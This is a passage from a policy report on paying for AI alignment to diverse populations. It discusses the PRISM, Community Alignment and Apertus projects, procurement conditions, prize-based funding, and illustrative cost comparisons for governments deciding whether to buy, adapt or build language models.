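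Funders can also buy the wrong data. If they pay by the hour of speech, collectors will record young men in cities, who are the easiest to reach, and a helpline may still fail to understand an elderly woman on a bad phone line. The center suggests that several people in similar but separate communities check each contribution, so that a group of friends can't approve one another's work.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

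*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the broadest open collections of preference data. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, asked about their backgrounds and values, and had each of them hold about six conversations with AI models. Two could be on any topic, two were on something important to the participant, and two were on something that divides people in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies, each linked to the participant's anonymous profile, so developers can see which people disagreed.

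Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average:

1,500 × 70/60 × £9 = £15,750

That is about $20,000, not counting the recruitment platform's fees or the researchers' time.

The models' rankings depended on who rated them. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, since even random groups of 100 people produced quite different rankings.

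PRISM also gives reason to doubt that customers will demand value alignment. On average, participants rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 out of 100, but the importance of a model reflecting their values at only 54, though they disagreed widely about the latter.

Participants had to speak English, so a farmer in Kano who speaks only Hausa could not have taken part. Only the British and American samples, of about 300 people each, came close to representing their countries. The other participants were mostly educated people who do online tasks for money.

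Meta's Community Alignment dataset covers fewer countries in more depth. Zhang and colleagues collected it from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which lets developers measure disagreement about a single reply. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. If we assume each comparison took three minutes, participants earned between $330,000 and $1.05 million in total, or $65,000 to $210,000 per country. Recruitment, translation and quality checks cost extra, but participants' pay alone probably doesn't keep Nigeria out of such datasets.

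The survey that preceded the dataset found that the English replies of 21 models matched only 41% of people's preferences. The prompts were everyday requests, such as travel recommendations and help with writing, and preferences varied greatly within each of the five countries but little between them. Separate national versions would therefore miss most of the disagreement about such requests. Countries probably differ more on marriage and authority, as they do in the World Values Survey.

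How developers generate candidate answers matters more than how many models they use. The researchers trained a large Llama model to prefer traditional values and had GPT-4o compare its replies with those of the original. When the candidates were four ordinary replies from one model, the trained version won 50% of the comparisons, no better than the original. It won 53% with ordinary replies from 21 models, and 82% with replies that one model wrote to represent diverse values. GPT-4o also chose the preferred answers used in training, so the result shows that a model can learn a preference, but not that people share GPT-4o's idea of what is traditional.

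The dataset also has gaps. Participants had to read instructions in English, 69% of the Indian participants were men, and many people over 55 needed help by video call. The researchers published a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity but couldn't balance it by education. They also excluded politics and human rights from the prompts they prepared, although participants could raise these subjects themselves.

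A company pays for this kind of work to lower its own F, and if it publishes the data, as Meta did, it lowers F for others too. The data helps Brazilians or Indians only if developers train on the differences between them instead of averaging those differences out.

### Apertus and its charter

In September 2025, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing center released Apertus, a model with 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report training it on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. They left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. Anyone can download the weights, the training code and the scripts that prepare the data. The Swiss public pays for the computing, and the release lowers F for developers everywhere.

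To train Apertus's values, the developers used an existing reward model built on Llama for ordinary questions and wrote the Swiss AI Charter for controversial ones. The charter's 11 articles draw on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. One article covers fair group decisions, and another requires that humans keep ultimate control over AI.

They then asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article, and analyzed answers from the roughly 88% who passed an attention check. Among those who took a side, average agreement was 97.3%, and the lowest was 92.6%, for an article telling chatbots to educate people without giving licensed professional advice. Including undecided answers, 90.8% of all answers were favorable.

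This is weaker evidence of alignment than it seems, because the articles call for accuracy, courtesy, safety and respect for people's choices, and few people anywhere would object to those. When participants in PRISM wrote their own instructions for an AI, factuality, professionalism and harmlessness were among the main themes. People start to disagree when they apply such principles. If a woman in Zurich asks whether to give up her job to care for her father, the model should respect her autonomy and consider long-term consequences under the charter, but the charter doesn't specify which matters more.

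Alibaba's Qwen3-32B made many of those decisions. The developers gave it the charter and had it rate each candidate reply from 1 to 9, without reasoning or explanation. It then compared the five highest-rated replies in pairs, and training moved Apertus towards the winners. Haslett and colleagues found that Qwen3 answered questions about morality more like an American than a Chinese person, and Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Meta's Llama keep some of Llama's preferences. So although Apertus was trained from scratch on Swiss public computers, it may have picked up some of its values from Alibaba and Meta. The developers tested Qwen's judgments on answers that Qwen had deliberately made worse. This shows that it can recognize a bad answer, but not that it weighs values as Swiss people do.

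Because the developers published their method, anyone can see this problem and train a version with a different judge. A panel of Swiss residents could rate a few thousand of the same replies to show where Qwen's ratings differ from theirs.

A public model also needs regular updates. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* reports that the July 2026 version took another 4 trillion tokens of training for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* adds that this version more closely follows the charter, now called the Apertus Charter. User feedback could help with later updates. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that the Swiss company Proton will share voluntary feedback from users of its chatbot. Proton is known for encrypted email, so its users may care more about privacy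 than other people do.

*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) counts four million downloads but finds that weaknesses on key tasks still limit the model's competitiveness. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the project isn't trying to compete with private frontier models. Apertus may have more influence as a base for other models. Swissinfo reports at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions, including one by Singapore's SEA-LION project. *Lia Rumantscha*, an October 2026 article on the Swiss media site persoenlich.com, reports that the model's Romansh has clearly improved. Romansh is Switzerland's fourth national language and has a tiny market. The Romansh umbrella organization says its own translation system contributed to the improvement.

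### Subsidized computing and purchasing conditions

Subsidized computing lowers F for whoever trains the model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the decision to build Apertus partly to the arrival of a public supercomputer with 11,000 AI chips. But computing support doesn't give developers data on what people value. South Korea values its latest computing support at about $30 million per team, and paying participants in a study the size of PRISM would cost less than 0.1% of that. The government could require each team to run such a study and publish the results.

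Purchasing conditions raise d, because a supplier that ignores them can lose the whole contract. An agency that already plans to buy a model could require tests with residents from several communities and insist on the right to keep the old version if a new one does worse. It would have to repeat the tests often, since the main providers replace or retire models within months to about a year, according to Lu and colleagues.

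There is little public evidence on whether such conditions change a model's values, partly because governments often keep these contracts confidential. Estonia obtained privacy terms and a tutor that follows the country's teaching criteria, so a small buyer can get concessions if it has something to offer. A supplier might build a special version for officials and leave the public's chatbot unchanged. Small states would have more influence if they bought together, but they would first have to agree on what to ask for.

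### Paying for a result

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product if someone develops it. The best-known example was for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a leading cause of death among young children. Manufacturers had little reason to build enough capacity for poor countries. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to raise the price manufacturers received for early doses that met a published specification. In return, manufacturers agreed to supply later doses at a low price. The Center for Global Development credits the pledge with spurring a market that delivered the vaccine to millions of children.

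In the cost model, such a pledge adds to S, but the funder pays only if the product works. The center would like a similar market for language data that pays contributors according to how many people their data helps to reach a service. It acknowledges that tracing a recording's effect on a trained model is technically hard and that it doesn't yet have a complete design.

A funder could avoid that problem by paying for the finished model's behavior. But a laboratory can't check advice about marriage against a specification the way it can check a vaccine. The contract would have to name the population and the main groups within it. Local people would write new cases for each test and keep them secret. The model would answer in its own words, and a new sample of people from each group would judge whether they found the answers acceptable.

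The contract must also specify how to combine the judgements. In this invented example, the majority is 80% of the population, and the two replies are possible answers to a Nigerian woman whose husband plans to marry a second wife.

| Reply | Majority who accept it | Minority who accept it | Whole population | Least satisfied group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the majority's religion | 90% | 20% | 76% | 20% |
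| Asks about her religion first | 72% | 65% | 70.6% | 65% |

A contract that paid for the average would reward the first reply. A fairer rule would be

pay if the smallest A_g ≥ 60%

where A_g is the share of group g that accepts the model's replies. The second reply passes this test and the first fails.

This rule would have problems too. A model could pass with bland replies that offend no one, so the judges would also have to say whether each reply helped. With 300 people in each group, the margin of error is about five points, so a result of 65% would only just clear a 60% pass mark. Funders would have to choose which groups count, and small groups left off the list would have no protection. The contract also needs safety rules that no vote can override, in case a group approves of advice to persecute someone.

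The pneumococcal vaccines were already in late development when donors made the pledge, so manufacturers knew roughly what they had to produce. AI developers know much less about how to match a divided population's values. A funder could start with a small prize that covers one country and is open to several developers, and promise larger sums only if independent panels judge the same models similarly.

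### Published results and local input

Once a company has tested its model in different countries, publishing the results costs almost nothing. This could raise d, because a bank in Lagos could see which model suits its customers and journalists could report on the worst models. PRISM's changing rankings show why one global score isn't enough. But companies would be tempted to publish only the tests they do best on, and a model that always picks the middle of a scale can score well on a survey without giving good advice. Results from independent testers who keep their questions secret would be more credible.

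Counts of supported languages are even easier to misuse. The Center for Global Development notes that Meta claims speech recognition in 1,600 languages, yet language AI has mistranslated medical and farming advice and falsely reported an Indian chief minister's death. Speech also varies among people who share a language. Swahili in eastern Congo differs from Swahili on the Kenyan coast, and a Rwandan mother may speak Kinyarwanda but use French words for her baby's symptoms. A company that lists a language should therefore publish how often its model makes serious errors in that language and where the people who checked the model's output live.

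Companies could also consult people in more countries about their written rules. This adds little to F, and the company would pay for it. Apertus suggests that asking people whether they support fairness or respect isn't very useful. Companies would learn more by showing people in Kano and Enugu several replies about the second wife and asking which rule would produce the reply they prefer. Because the company would still make the decision, it should publish what people asked for and which requests it rejected, so that others can tell whether the consultation changed anything.

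### Whether to buy or build

Lu and colleagues' framework describes several ways for governments to get a language model for public services, from buying a finished product to training a new one. The last column of this table is an inference from how values enter models.

| Route | What the government does | Where most of the values come from |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per use | sends requests to a company's model | the company |
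| Rent a dedicated copy | runs a fixed version in a controlled environment | the company |
| Add a local database | has a purchased model answer from official documents | the company, with local facts |
| License and retrain | does its own post-training on a commercial model | both |
| Form a joint venture | runs a partner's model on domestic computers | mostly the partner |
| Adapt open weights | trains a published model further | both |
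| Train from scratch | chooses the text and every later stage | the training text and whoever supplies examples and ratings |

Before it chooses, a government should ask what it needs the model for and whether people will use it when they already have ChatGPT. It then compares the routes on seven dimensions:

- sovereignty, including whether a foreign supplier could cut off the service
- privacy, safety and security
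- cost over the model's whole life
- effects on the domestic economy
- access to skilled staff, chips and electricity
- fit with local languages, culture and law
- how quickly prices and abilities are changing

The framework allows a mix of routes. A ministry might buy a model for routine letters and use one it controls for sensitive work, or it might buy now and build later. But a country that waits too long falls into what the paper calls "capability debt", because its engineers have missed years of practice. Small training projects and national tests keep the option of building later open at modest cost.

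The paper's practical advice comes from people who built SEA-LION and Apertus, who say pretraining is so expensive that adapting an open model often makes more sense when money or expertise is limited. SEA-LION's team reduced its largest model from 70 billion parameters to 27 billion because many users in the region couldn't afford to run the bigger one. The team also had to interview people in person about subjects such as farming and migrant work because the information wasn't online. Much smaller projects can also fail. New York City spent more than $600,000 on a legal chatbot and shut it down after it gave unreliable advice.

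These builders know the costs better than most outsiders, but they also have an interest in governments continuing to fund such projects. The framework assigns no weights to the seven dimensions, so two ministries could agree on every fact and still reach opposite decisions. It treats ownership as a way to keep a model consistent with national norms. But ownership gives a government control over the model's values, not evidence of what citizens want, as South Korea's contest shows. The paper recommends consulting civil society to build trust. A government would also need to measure which replies people prefer and decide what the model should do when people disagree.

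### What $10 million could buy

This illustration compares three ways to spend $10 million on alignment. Only the computing costs have sources. Lu and colleagues report that Olmo 3.1, an open American model with 32 billion parameters, took about 1.376 million GPU-hours and cost about $2.75 million, or $2 per GPU-hour. They also cite an estimate that a model's total development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final training run. For local data, raters and tests, the illustration reuses the invented cost of $1 million per population from the example about pooling in Southeast Asia. It leaves out salaries.

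| Use of the money | Final training run | With experiments | Left for local work | Populations covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data only | none | none | $10 million | 10 |
| Adapt a 70-billion-parameter open model, as SEA-LION v3 did | $0.15 million | $0.2–0.6 million | $9.4–9.8 million | 9 |
| Train a new model the size of Olmo 3.1 | $2.75 million | $3.3–11 million | up to $6.7 million | 0 to 6 |
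| Train a new model the size of Apertus | $12 million | $14.4–48 million | nothing | none |

Adapting open weights looks best for a government that wants a working model soon, because computing uses at most 6% of the budget. Shared data covers one more population but produces no model, so its value depends on whether developers use it. Building a new national model uses much of the money before anyone collects citizens' opinions, and on this budget the model would be smaller than Apertus.

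Computing prices make only a modest difference. South Korea's official valuation of its chips works out to almost $7 an hour, though these are newer and faster than the chips in the other examples. At that price, adapting the large model would cost at most about $2.1 million and leave enough for seven populations, while Apertus's final run alone would cost about $42 million. Salaries would widen the gap, because few people know how to pretrain a large model and technology companies compete to hire them.

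The options also stay useful for different lengths of time. An adapted model loses its advantage when a better base model comes out, but its developers can use the same data to adapt the new one. Shared data stays useful longest, although people's values change, so someone has to ask them again every few years. A government that builds its own model also gains skills and control, which are not included in the table. If those are its real goals, it should pay for them out of a larger budget and keep the money for local panels separate.

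### Who chooses, and who gets outvoted

Every public measure gives officials a chance to choose values for citizens. Lu and colleagues note that some governments may see culturally aligned models as a way to preserve traditions that younger people are abandoning. Such a model would reflect the values the state wants young people to have, and could match their actual values less well than ChatGPT does. Governments can reduce this danger by letting an independent body run the panels and publish the results, including the disagreements. Citizens also need to be free to use other chatbots, though both protections are least likely in the countries where people most need them.

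Even an independent panel can leave minorities worse off. Kirk and colleagues drew groups of people from their American sample, let each group choose its favorite model, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. When 100 white people chose, the model tended to suit the population slightly better on average than when a representative group of 100 chose, but it suited people who weren't white less well, which the average alone would not show.

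Larger groups generally chose better, but they couldn't remove the conflict. Americans preferred even the most popular model only 45% of the time when they saw it with up to three others. Whichever model a majority or an average selected, most people would therefore have preferred another. Developers can reduce the problem by offering several sets of defaults, or by training a model to ask a question before assuming what the user believes.

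### Which measures suit which cases

Countries with many users and little revenue, such as India, are the best candidates for shared preference data. The market there already justifies some spending, so a lower F could lead several companies to work on values as well as language. Indian states or foundations could start by funding data in the languages that OpenAI and Anthropic both left out, such as Assamese and Maithili.

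For Wolof or Khmer, free data probably won't be enough, because companies would still earn little from using it. Donors could pay a regional project to adapt an open model, and later offer a prize open to any developer. The speakers' governments should help run such a project, or their languages may be dropped if funding runs short, as happened to Khmer and Lao in one version of SEA-LION.

Small, rich countries such as Iceland and Estonia can pay for their own tests and put conditions in the contracts they already sign. They have little reason to train a model from scratch unless they want to build the skills to do so. South Korea wants those skills, and it can add panels on values to its computing subsidies for a tiny fraction of what the subsidies cost.

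In China and the Emirates, more state money could strengthen the government's control over models' output. Foundations and foreign universities could instead publish independent tests and open data for developers outside state control to use. This would do little for someone who can use only approved models, or for the shopkeeper whose import papers go through the government's system.

The United States and Germany don't need subsidies to attract AI companies. Their religious or conservative citizens would gain more if companies published alignment results for different groups and let users choose between defaults. Companies can afford to do both, but the evidence so far gives them little reason to expect that users would pay more as a result.
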